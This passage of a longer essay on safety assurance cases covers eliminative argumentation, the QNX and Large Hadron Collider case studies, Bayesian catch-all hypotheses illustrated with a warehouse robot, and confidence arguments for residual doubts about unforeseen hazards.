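The score depends on how engineers divide up their doubts. In the program example, they could argue about paths through the program instead of blocks. The test covers one of the two paths, so the same test gives 1|2 instead of 3|4. Engineers could also improve a score without new evidence by splitting a doubt they have already removed. If they split "the design is no longer current" into one doubt about the markings and another about the layout, the keypad's score rises from 4|6 to 5|7.

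Counting doubts also gives each one the same weight. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that the number should reflect how likely or important each doubt is, but in 2012 they left that weighting for a later report.

For unknown unknowns, the worst problem is that a perfect score covers only the doubts on the list. A careless team that thinks of two doubts and removes both gets 2|2, which counts as total confidence under the method, while a careful team that removes eighteen of the twenty it thinks of gets 18|20. Even if a team lists the doubt that its list is incomplete, that counts as only one doubt. If each of the three keypad errors had six doubts and the engineers removed them all, the whole keypad would score 18|19 and look almost finished, although the remaining doubt covers every design error nobody has thought of.

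Goodenough and colleagues reply mainly that people should look at the doubts that remain, and they call the second number in the score "not so interesting". In the program example, 3|4 and 1|2 both leave one doubt, so the remaining work is the same under either way of counting. This answers much of the objection about splitting. It also helps with the objection about weight, because a reader who sees the remaining doubts can judge how serious each one is. But it makes the score nearly useless, so engineers might as well publish the list of remaining doubts instead.

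They also reply that every case has to stop somewhere, and that a confidence map shows reviewers where. That is an advantage, but reviewers can't tell from the map whether the engineers stopped too soon.

Two of the method's inventors, Goodenough and Weinstock, later conceded much of this point. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) write that listing doubts only shifts the question to "Have all doubts been identified?" They recommend a further argument, for example that experienced people used a systematic method to search for failures. Engineers should then tell the people responsible for the system about the remaining doubt. Rushby wants much the same evidence about the search to support the claim that a hazard list is complete.

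### The same argument as a double negative

Bloomfield and colleagues fit eliminative argumentation into Assurance 2.0 using what they call an exact defeater. An exact defeater is the precise negation of a claim, whereas an ordinary defeater only has to cast doubt on it. To show that a new light is OK, an electrician first asserts that it is *not* OK, then lists the possible reasons (a faulty bulb, switch or wiring) and refutes each one. Refuting them all shows that the assertion is false, and therefore that the light is OK.

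A fault in the bulb, the switch or the wiring is enough to make the light faulty. But it doesn't follow that the light works when all three are sound, because the power may be off. Logicians call this mistaken inference denying the antecedent. Refuting the three faults proves that the light is OK only if the list is complete, meaning that the light is faulty *if and only if* it has one of those faults.

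A positive argument needs the same premise, so rephrasing it as a double negative still leaves room for unforeseen failures. The risk of this mistake is one reason Assurance 2.0 normally treats a claim as unsupported, rather than false, when the reasons for it fail.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments, which build up reasons to believe something good about the system. In a regulated industry, several layers of review should already catch mistakes and excessive optimism. By the time a case reaches its evaluators, the engineers should have settled every doubt, so the doubts serve mainly as commentary. They quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". They still think negative arguments can counter complacency, and let engineers who like the method put an exact defeater near the top of a case.

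Both forms need a complete list, so the practical question is which one makes people search harder for what is missing. The best evidence comes from companies that have used the method.

### An operating system with six earlier safety cases

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system that it certifies against safety standards for cars and other electronic systems. Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that the company wrote assurance cases for the system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Each time, it prepared one argument in Goal Structuring Notation for the auditors and a second, using probabilities, to convince its own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors.

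For the 2018 certification, the company added eliminative argumentation to the first kind of argument and dropped the second. Engineers now had to argue that the system was unsafe and then try to defeat their own arguments. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, some in the company's procedures and some in the product. They fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others took longer to fix, and for these the company sent the certification body thirteen requests, each describing a departure from the standard and a plan to correct it.

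One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on their code before a colleague reviewed it. In earlier years, the safety team asked whether programmers were following this process. They said yes, and a random audit supported their answer. In 2018 the team asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when programmers had *not* followed it. Some programmers replied that people always published the results for the first version of their code, but not always for the corrected versions. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

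The team also doubted whether customers were receiving the regular list of safety-related bugs on time, and found that it was sometimes late. It also doubted whether the faults engineers deliberately introduced during testing resembled the random errors in real use. The team could not fully remove that doubt, so it took steps to make the tests more realistic.

This is good evidence that changing the question can reveal problems, because the product was the same and six earlier cases had missed them. Hobbs cautions that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes. The 2018 team may also have benefited from taking a fresh look. The problem with the code check was not an unknown unknown for the company as a whole, because some of its programmers already knew about it. The method brought their knowledge to the people writing the case. Hobbs says that similar questions also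 uncovered design and implementation problems, but he does not say whether anyone had suspected those beforehand.

### The Large Hadron Collider

A beam in the Large Hadron Collider carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If the beam becomes unstable, a protection system has to steer it out of the ring within 400 millionths of a second and into a large block of graphite. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe an eliminative argument for this system. The argument has 509 elements, of which 105 are doubts.

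One claim is that the protection system will pass on the order to remove the beam in time. A doubt is that the cable loop that carries the signal may be damaged. The answer is that the signal permits the beam to *continue*, so a broken loop has the same effect as an order to remove the beam.

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues measured how well eliminative argumentation worked. Four people built the case from public documents. The work took 91.9 working days, including some part-time review. Three experts from CERN, who also co-wrote the paper, then checked the case. They agreed that all 102 doubts the team had considered relevant were relevant, and they identified six more that the team had missed or misclassified. The team had dismissed two of these and written three as claims, and only one was entirely new. By this measure, the team found 102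 of 108 relevant doubts, or 94 percent.

Like the experiments with language models, this measure leaves out any doubt that neither group had. The experts were also reviewing a finished argument, which may have drawn their attention to the doubts already in it. Viger and colleagues expect lower scores for less mature systems. The collider had been running for years, and about 90 percent of the relevant doubts were already known to CERN's experts and at least partly covered in the documents.

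The two papers describe the other ten doubts differently. Millet and colleagues call them unmitigated risks and say the experts confirmed them. The later paper says more cautiously that the experts confirmed the doubts were relevant and that the public documents did not detail them. CERN may have dealt with some of them in documents the team never saw.

The doubts also helped the team connect different parts of the system. Each of the four main parts had its own engineer and its own branch of the argument. The engineer working on the graphite block could show that it would safely absorb a normal beam, but the equipment that removes the beam does not control how densely the particles are packed. The doubt about density stayed open until the team linked it to the branch about monitoring the beam. They found six such links between branches, all beneath doubts. Engineers who only collected support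 for their own part might have overlooked them.

Diemert and Joyce had earlier used the method on seven industrial systems, mostly in cars and railways. They reported informally that it increased confidence and helped independent assessors. None of the projects had a second team write a conventional case for the same system at the same time, so nobody has yet measured how many extra problems the method finds.

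### Removing doubts by degrees

The original method treats a doubt as either removed or remaining, but in practice evidence often weakens a doubt without removing it, and better evidence may arrive later. Diemert and colleagues therefore speak of "resolving" doubts, and have engineers write down in advance the level of confidence (unknown, low, moderate or high) that each combination of evidence would justify.

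Their simplest example is the doubt that a sorting routine contains a defect. A code inspection and successful tests together justify moderate confidence that it has none. A mathematical proof would justify high confidence, but nobody has produced one. The case records the proof as unavailable, so readers can see the current level of confidence and what would raise it.

They also apply the idea to part of an argument about air traffic control, which draws on Raytheon Canada's work for the country's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, a controller's screen may show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. An aircraft from elsewhere may arrive with a code already in use, so the argument has to show that the software will detect the duplicate and that people will resolve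 it quickly enough.

Some of the evidence for detection comes from simulations, which may not cover enough situations. The engineers based the simulations on real operations, which on its own justifies only low confidence. An analysis showing that the simulations also cover the identified hazardous scenarios would justify high confidence, but it is unavailable. Under this example's own rules, the low confidence carries upwards through the argument, so the engineers cannot claim high confidence that they have dealt with arriving aircraft.

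This is more informative than a count, because one weak piece of evidence can limit confidence in the whole argument. But it relies on engineers' judgement to set the levels, and Diemert and colleagues are still working on how to combine them formally. The missing analysis would also cover only *identified* hazardous scenarios, so once it was done, the engineers could rate their confidence in the simulations as high even if the simulations left out a dangerous situation nobody had thought of.

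## The possibility missing from the list: the catch-all hypothesis

Hazard lists and eliminative argumentation both depend on what philosophers of science call eliminative inference. People list the possible explanations, rule out all but one, and accept the one that is left. Philosophers have long argued about when to trust this reasoning.

*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the problem to the French physicist Pierre Duhem and to John Stuart Mill. Duhem considered two theories of light, one that it consists of particles and one that it is a wave. An experiment that refutes the particle theory proves the wave theory only if light has to be one or the other. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true, but Duhem doubted that two hypotheses in physics ever exhaust the possibilities.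 Mill had warned that besides the hypotheses people consider, there are probably "a thousand more" that nothing in our experience equips us to conceive.

So ruling out the other hypotheses supports the remaining one only to the extent that the list was complete. Engineers who doubt that it was complete can use probability theory to estimate how much support remains.

### A hypothesis with no content

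Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating probabilities given new evidence. You multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Then you divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

The last step requires a complete list. In a 1962 discussion, reposted in 2015 as *The "catch-all" factor*, the statistician G. A. Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility. He thought it "just not true" that we can ever list every hypothesis that might explain some data.

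The usual way to fix an incomplete list of hypotheses is to add one more, that none of the others is true. This makes the list complete by definition. For light, the list becomes particles, waves, or something else. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, credits the name "catchall hypothesis" to the philosopher Abner Shimony.

Bayes' theorem also requires a likelihood for the catch-all, "something else", and Salmon calls this number "totally intractable". The catch-all includes all the hypotheses nobody has thought of yet, some of which would make the evidence certain and others impossible. Its likelihood is an average over these hypotheses and any others it includes, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can weight hypotheses that nobody has stated. Salmon thinks that estimating this likelihood would mean guessing the future history of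 science.

People can easily leave out the catch-all, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they compared the wave and particle theories of light. In 1831 David Brewster pointed out that some gases block light of one precise wavelength but let through light of almost the same wavelength. Neither theory could explain the resulting dark lines in the spectrum. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at this point. The lines turned out to be connected with the stability of atoms, a problem that helped to overthrow classical physics.

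### What a passed test does to the catch-all

Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to stop for people. Everyone in the training videos wore an orange vest, so the robot may have learned to stop for orange vests instead. The engineers give the intended rule a prior probability of 0.6 and the vest rule 0.3. They assign the remaining 0.1 to the catch-all hypothesis that the robot follows some rule they have not thought of.

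They test the robot by having someone without a vest walk in front of it. A robot with the intended rule always passes. A robot with the vest rule passes 5 percent of the time, because it occasionally stops for some other reason. A robot with an unlisted rule passes with an unknown probability *q*. The robot passes, and the probabilities change as follows.

| What the robot has learned | Before the test | Chance of passing | After, if *q* = 0 | After, if *q* = 0.5 | After, if *q* = 1 |
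|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stop for people | 0.60 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| To stop for orange vests | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Something not on the list | 0.10 | *q* | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

For the last column, the three products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. They add up to 0.715, and 0.6 divided by 0.715 is about 0.84.

The test nearly eliminates the vest rule whatever *q* is. If *q* is 1, the intended rule and the catch-all share the roughly 0.28 of probability that the vest rule loses, in proportion to their priors. A passed test can therefore make it *more* probable that the robot is doing something nobody considered, and in this example it does so whenever *q* is above about 0.68.

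A high *q* is quite plausible. Suppose the robot has learned to stop for anything that moves. The person in the test is walking, so the robot passes every time, but it would drive into someone standing still at a shelf. Repeating the test doesn't help. If *q* is 1, the intended rule stays six times as probable as the catch-all after any number of passes, so its probability can never exceed 6/7, or about 0.86. A test with a stationary person would expose the problem, but the testers would have to realize that movement might matter, or include such a person by luck.

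If the engineers left out the catch-all, they would divide all the probability between the two named rules, two to one, and the passed test would raise the probability of the intended rule to 0.98, as the table shows. They would get the same figure by including the catch-all and setting *q* to 0, which means assuming that the test would have caught every unlisted rule.

Measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim have the same weakness. A common one divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The claim about the robot can be false because of the vest rule or because of something unlisted, so the second probability depends on *q*. The ratio is about 27 if *q* is 0 and about 3.5 if *q* is 1. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, notes that all the standard measures of confirmation depend on the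 probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Reporting such a measure as a single number therefore requires a guess about *q*, which may go unstated.

The best-known rivals alone can give a poor estimate of that probability, even if they account for most of the chance that the claim is false. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) dispute this kind of shortcut in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*. The vest rule accounts for three-quarters of the chance that the robot has learned the wrong thing, and its pass rate is 5 percent. But if *q* is 1, the pass rate for wrong rules as a whole is about 29 percent. The vest rule is also unrepresentative of wrong rules because the engineers designed the test to catch it.

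### Should anyone expect unlisted alternatives?

A critic could say that the prior of 0.1 for the catch-all is arbitrary, and that without a specific alternative there is no reason to set aside any probability. Kyle Stanford tries to supply a reason from the history of science with his argument from unconceived alternatives.

Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly had one or a few theories that fitted the evidence well, and later scientists then found a radically different theory that fitted the same evidence equally well. The earlier scientists had never considered the later theory. This happened as physics moved from Aristotle's account of motion to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. He infers that scientists today are probably missing alternatives too.

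*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises his detailed cases, which come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly cause the similar features of their children, and did not consider that both might have a common cause, the inherited material we now call genes. Francis Galton did not consider that whether a unit of heredity takes effect might depend on its relations to other units. August Weismann did not conceive of a way for specialised cells to keep full copies of an organism's hereditary information. In the terms of the robot example, these cases have a high *q*, because the missing theory fitted the evidence of the time and so could not have been ruled out by it.

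Philip Kitcher replies that critics should produce a rival explanation, and scientists will then consider whether it is serious enough to threaten their confidence. Shimony argues similarly in *Vindication* that if we let suspicion of unspecified biases undermine every check of a hypothesis, we let scepticism "block the road to inquiry". This is sensible advice for someone deciding what to investigate next, because an unspecified doubt gives them nothing to test. It is less convincing for someone deciding whether to put a robot among people, because an unlisted hazard can injure someone before anyone has described it, whereas a scientist who accepts a false theory can usually correct it later.

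Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith object that Stanford's evidence concerns individuals. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed alternatives that the scientific community found fairly soon afterwards, and today's community is much larger. This is a good defence of science as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a safety case, which a small team usually writes to a deadline. It does give that team a reason to bring in many outside reviewers and allow them enough time.

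Other critics point out that discarded theories often contained parts that later scientists kept. Stanford answers that this helps only if scientists can tell in advance which parts will last. It helps a safety case even less, because a case that is right about nine hazards can still omit the one that kills somebody. Mizrahi objects that if unconceived alternatives are a reason to doubt scientific theories, they are also a reason to doubt philosophical ones, including Stanford's.

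Ruhmkorff's own objection is statistical. Stanford studied theories that scientists later replaced, which one would expect to have had alternatives that nobody had thought of at the time. The sample leaves out theories that scientists still accept, some of which may have no serious rival left to find. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to confirm that a place has none.

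This objection seriously weakens any estimate of *how often* alternatives are missing, but it doesn't show that the list is complete in a given case. A later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, accepts that defenders of a theory must provide evidence that no plausible alternatives remain, though it gives science a better chance than Stanford does of eventually gaining that evidence. Safety engineers have the same burden when they claim that a hazard list is complete. They can sometimes meet it, for example by listing every block of a short program. Stanford limits his argument to subjects where there is good reason to doubt that people can exhaust the possibilities.

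### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Calculated risks have a similar gap. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. To get the overall chance, they split it in two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

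Here X means that the catastrophe occurs, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first half of the formula is just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. The total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. In their own example, Ord and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at 1 in 1,000, which brings the total to just over one in a million.

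A much lower calculated probability would hardly change the total. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If we replace one in a billion with that figure in the formula and keep the other two numbers, the total is still about one in 10 million.

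Ord and colleagues look at several error rates to judge how often arguments are flawed. One group estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. None of these is a rate for safety cases, and many of the errors would not change the main conclusion. But these rates make it hard to believe that the chance of a serious flaw is anywhere near one in a billion.

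The paper divides possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, which is a calculation error. Astronomers predicting an asteroid's path must decide whether to model only the asteroid and the Earth or to include the other planets, and a wrong choice is a model error. Overlooking a hazard is also a model error, because it leaves something out of the model, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal it.

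Ord and colleagues argue that if the calculation of a tiny risk is flawed, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. The correction therefore matters mainly for very small risks with very high stakes. If the calculated risk is 10 percent, a small chance of a flaw makes little difference.

They also recommend adding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two teams working from the same incomplete hazard list will miss the same hazard. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that a flaw in one argument also affects the other, the chance that both are flawed rises to 1 in 10,000.

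The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is as hard to estimate as *q*. If it is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the total becomes 1 in 100,000. The formula is most useful for showing how much the total depends on this guess.

### Three ways to handle the catch-all

Engineers could reserve some probability for the catch-all, as in the robot example. Salmon reports that Shimony favoured "a fairly high prior" for it, because experience shows that science is difficult. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, note that Shimony suggested giving it no number, and they agree. But without a number, the results are very vague. If the engineers leave both the reserve and *q* open, the intended rule could have any probability from almost 0 to 0.98. Fixing the reserve at 0.1 narrows this to between 0.84 and 0.98, a range they could report honestly if they explained where the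 0.1 came from.

Norton, a philosopher critical of Bayesian methods, objects that ordinary probabilities run from belief to disbelief and cannot represent ignorance. Engineers who reserve 0.1 for the catch-all commit to being 90 percent sure that the true rule is on their list, when they may have no idea.

The probability reserved for the catch-all also shrinks, because each new hypothesis takes part of it. John Earman described new hypotheses as "shaven off" from the catch-all and worried that later ones would get too little probability to have a fair chance. This is a serious problem for safety engineers, because a team that keeps discovering hazards has reason to expect more, yet its reserve shrinks with each discovery.

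Salmon's solution is to compare only the hypotheses people have stated. The intended rule started out twice as probable as the vest rule, and it was 20 times as likely to pass the test, so it is now 40 times as probable. This calculation does not involve *q*. But it only compares the two rules. Both could still be improbable, and a regulator needs to know how likely the robot is to hit someone.

Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest working with such conditional probabilities most of the time and reopening the catch-all when something prompts a new hypothesis. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for *Salmonella*. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20 percent if it does not. All five test positive. If she thought the two possibilities equally probable beforehand, a careless kitchen is now over three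 million times as probable as a careful one.

But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about 3 times in 10,000. So she considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Her comparison of the first two hypotheses was correct, but it was a poor guide to what had happened because it left out the third.

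The inspector had a warning because her results were surprising under both hypotheses she had listed. Engineers whose system passes a safety test get no such warning, because a pass is what they would expect if the system works as intended. They would therefore have to reopen the catch-all on a schedule, or whenever the system or its surroundings change.

A company could also estimate the catch-all's probability from past surprises. Salmon treats prior probabilities as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. If 5 of a company's last 50 safety cases turned out to have missed a serious hazard, it could reserve a probability of 0.1 for a missed hazard in the next one. Statisticians can estimate the probability of unseen events from counts of those already seen, but the company would still have to decide which past systems resemble the new one. Ruhmkorff's objection applies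 here too. Accident reports over-represent safety cases that missed something, while a company's own records leave out hazards that have not yet caused trouble.

The company could roughly estimate *q* from past surprises if it counted those found in testing as well as those found in service. Suppose earlier projects had 20 serious faults that nobody had listed, and testing exposed 15 of them before release. The other five passed, so *q* is about 0.25. In the robot example, this would give the intended rule a probability of 0.94 and the catch-all 0.04. The true *q* is probably higher, because the count omits faults that neither testing nor service has revealed.

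## Confidence arguments and the acceptance of residual doubt

Most safety engineers explain in words why they trust their hazard list, tests and reasoning, and which doubts they have accepted, rather than putting a probability on what the list leaves out. In 2011 Hawkins and colleagues complained that engineers usually mixed these explanations into the safety argument itself, and proposed a separate confidence argument for them.

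### Two arguments instead of one

Under this proposal, the safety argument contains only claims about how the system directly causes or prevents a hazard, such as "The pump stops at the maximum dose." The claim "The testers were qualified" goes in the confidence argument, because a tester's qualifications are a reason to believe the test report but neither cause nor prevent an overdose.

A test report can mislead in many ways, and if engineers address all of them in a single argument, a reader has to work through them to find out what prevents an overdose. Hawkins and colleagues also think single arguments fill up with material that people include "just in case", which makes gaps harder to spot.

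The two arguments connect at assurance claim points, which engineers draw as small black rectangles on the lines of the safety diagram. Each one marks something that the engineers have asserted and now need to justify:

- **Inferences.** Why are the smaller claims enough to establish the larger one? For example, why does controlling every listed hazard make the pump safe?
- **Context.** Why is the background information, such as the hazard list or the description of the patients, right for this argument?
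- **Evidence.** Why does this test report or analysis support this claim?

Engineers have to argue separately that context and evidence are trustworthy and that they are appropriate. A laboratory can carry out a stress test perfectly and still have chosen the wrong test. Hawkins and colleagues say that trustworthiness is generally easier to show.

At each claim point, the engineers must show that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that they have identified its assurance deficits (the gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence), and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. A deficit is acceptable if filling the gap would probably not turn up evidence against the assertion, or if the rest of the safety argument would hold despite such evidence.

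### One claim point of the insulin pump

The safety argument for the insulin pump relies on a design document. If the document does not match the pump, the engineers may have written a sound case for a different pump. Part of the confidence argument at this claim point looks like this:

- Claim: the remaining doubts about the document's trustworthiness are acceptable.
  - Doubt: the word processor may have corrupted the document. *Acceptable, for two reasons.*
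    - Nobody has reported such faults in the word processor.
    - Testing and analysis of the pump itself would reveal an error in the document.
  - Doubt: the engineers may have used the wrong version. *Not developed in the example.*

A separate branch covers whether the document is appropriate, and deals with the possibility that a patient has altered the pump.

The second reason for accepting the word-processor doubt is strong when the document contains a false statement. If the document gives a maximum dose of 25 units and the pump stops at 2.5, a test will expose the mismatch. The reason is weaker when a page is missing, because testers who plan from the document may never test what that page described. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to check whether separate lines of argument share an underlying deficit, and the missing page would be one.

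The example develops only the claim that the remaining doubts are acceptable. It leaves out the argument that the engineers have identified all the important doubts about the document, and that argument matters most for an unforeseen failure.

### How much doubt is worth removing

Engineers could go on collecting evidence forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. Hawkins and colleagues adapt one from British law, which requires the people responsible for a system to reduce its risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Roughly, they must add a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013) warn in *Interpreting ALARP* that people often misinterpret the principle.

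When the rule is applied to confidence, the effort engineers spend on a deficit should reflect the risk it poses. Experts judge how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would weaken the safety argument. If the risk is too high, the engineers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument.

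Suppose nobody has checked the pump's software for infinite loops. If a loop could silence the alarm, the check is worth a good deal of money, but the engineers might reasonably accept the doubt if a separate circuit would sound the alarm anyway.

This rule is harder to apply to doubts than to physical risks. An engineer deciding whether to put a guard on a machine knows what injury the guard prevents, and often how common that injury is. An engineer deciding whether to investigate a doubt has to estimate what the analysis would find before doing it. A team that is wrongly confident about its software will conclude that the analysis isn't worth the cost. The estimate is more trustworthy when the company has relevant experience, such as a record of how often the same analysis found loops in its earlier products.

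### How a defeater becomes a residual doubt

In Assurance 2.0, engineers can accept a defeater as a residual doubt and ignore it when judging whether the argument is sound, but *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires them to justify doing so. For each doubt, they consider how likely they are to be wrong in treating it as residual and the worst that could happen if they are. The combined risk must fall below a threshold for concern.

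Bloomfield and Rushby use four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt is above the threshold | Engineers must eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Engineers must keep track of the number and the combined risk |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in number and combined severity | Engineers may accept the group |
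| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | Engineers may accept them |

Their example of a minor doubt comes from static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it. The tool may try to prove that the program never divides by zero. Sometimes it can't prove this either way, so it issues a warning that a person has to check, and people make mistakes. Ten such warnings might be tolerable, but not a hundred. Warnings about programming style may be negligible however many there are.

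The risk can grow with the number of warnings a person has dismissed. Suppose each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding a dangerous fault. With ten warnings, the chance of at least one such fault is at most 1 in 1,000. With a hundred, it could be nearly 1 in 100. Engineers could reduce the risk by using a better tool or a different kind of analysis.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) derives a general form of this limit. It sorts residual doubts into three groups: a step may have left something out, the evidence may be misleading, or the reasoning may not apply to this system. The probability that the claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities of these doubts. This holds only if the engineers have correctly identified all the doubts, so a hazard nobody has thought of can make the true probability higher than the calculated limit.

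For now, they suggest that experts set the threshold and judge the risks as best they can. They do not allow engineers to accept every doubt this way. If somebody suspects that a reasoning step is wrong, the engineers have to investigate and eliminate the problem.

### Recording who accepted what

Bloomfield and Rushby insist that accepting a doubt must be a conscious decision and that engineers must record it in the case. For example, a system may survive two faults, and experience may suggest that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. The engineers could assume that there will be no more than two, or record as a defeater that the argument does not cover a third. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because it makes the concern more explicit.

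The assessor who reviews the case then writes a first-person "sentencing statement", giving their judgement that the system is safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. The assessor explains why they understand the system, which doubts they explored, and what evidence could disprove the judgement. Keeping the statement with the engineers' reasons for accepting each doubt lets later readers see who accepted what and why. That would help if, for example, the system went on longer missions, where a third fault is more likely.

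### Doubts that nobody has named

Engineers can classify a doubt only after somebody has stated it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) partly relax this requirement in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They now use the term "residual concerns", which can include a missing or unknown part of the argument, or a general worry that nobody can specify. An engineer could therefore write "there may be hazards we have not found" and mark it as residual.

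The concern that engineers have missed a hazard is hard to classify. An unknown hazard could lead to the worst thing the system can do, which for an insulin pump is to kill the patient. The concern can therefore fall below the threshold only if the engineers are very unlikely to have missed a hazard, and they need evidence about their search to show that. Marking the concern as residual makes it visible but does not provide this evidence.

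Hawkins's 2025 version of the infusion pump example includes such evidence. He raises the challenge that the hazard log may be incomplete and answers it in two ways. The first is a confidence argument that qualified people followed a rigorous, clearly defined process and that others reviewed the result. The second is that users report any new hazards they encounter after release.

His log starts with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. He then adds allergic reactions, because experience with earlier pumps had revealed them. The corrected log still omits electric shock, which was on the 2011 list. This is a simplified teaching example, so the omission does not count against his method. But the confidence argument's claims about the people and the process could all be true and the log could still have this gap. User reports might reveal the missing hazard, though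 perhaps only after somebody had received a shock.

### Where the checking stops

A confidence argument can also be wrong. Engineers might cite a training certificate as evidence that the testers were qualified, but somebody could doubt the certificate too. Hawkins and colleagues let engineers stop justifying their evidence when "no reasonable observer would deny" that the document they cite is positive evidence for the claim.

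Requiring only some evidence sets a low bar. A certificate is some evidence that a tester is competent, but a reasonable observer may still doubt that the tester is competent enough. The engineers have to settle that when they judge whether the remaining deficits are acceptable. Assurance 2.0 also leaves the stopping point to judgement. The team stops at indefeasibility, when it is confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

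Reviewers can at least see where the engineers stopped, as they can with the confidence maps of eliminative argumentation. The more serious weakness is that one team may write both the safety argument and the confidence argument. If its members have never heard of attacks over Bluetooth, they may leave them out of both the hazard list and the list of reasons to doubt it. An independent reviewer who has worked on other connected devices is more likely to notice the omission.

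### Whether a second argument improves review

Critics such as Leveson already complain that safety cases can become paperwork exercises, and a full confidence argument would add much more paperwork. The parts of the 2011 pump argument that Hawkins and colleagues draw contain 11 safety claims and ten claim points, three on inferences and seven on context. Their full pattern requires three confidence claims for each inference and six for each piece of context (three for trustworthiness and three for appropriateness). The 11 safety claims would therefore need 51 confidence claims, not counting any discussion of deficits.

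Hawkins and colleagues accept that covering every assertion may be impractical in a large case, and suggest giving priority to those that matter most for reducing risk. Hawkins's 2025 method calls for a confidence argument only when a specific challenge needs one. Engineers can also rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, show that people will use the system as intended, or monitor it in service. For example, he now rebuts the worry about tampering by citing tests that show the pump is tamper-proof. This saves work, but an assertion that nobody challenges gets no confidence argument. The 2011 approach, when applied in full, requires engineers to examine even the assertions that seem obvious.

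Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015) argue in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument also makes it harder to see them together. They instead place a short rationale for confidence at each step of the safety argument, which readers can show or hide. They tried this on an infusion pump's draft assurance case, which had more than 600 elements. One reviewer found 127 defeaters, and soon gave up a checklist of five defeater types because searching freely was more efficient. The researchers then addressed a selection of the defeaters, some of them by changing the main argument without adding a confidence argument.

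The study shows that looking for doubts was productive, but it had no comparison, so it doesn't show that writing a confidence argument helped. Hawkins and colleagues report from "preliminary experience" that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument makes both clearer and the core safety argument smaller. The core argument shrinks because material is moved out of it. Hawkins leaves further validation of his 2025 method to later work. A better test would put the same deliberate flaws in two versions of a case, one with a combined argument and one with separate arguments, give each version to a different group of reviewers, and count the flaws each group found.

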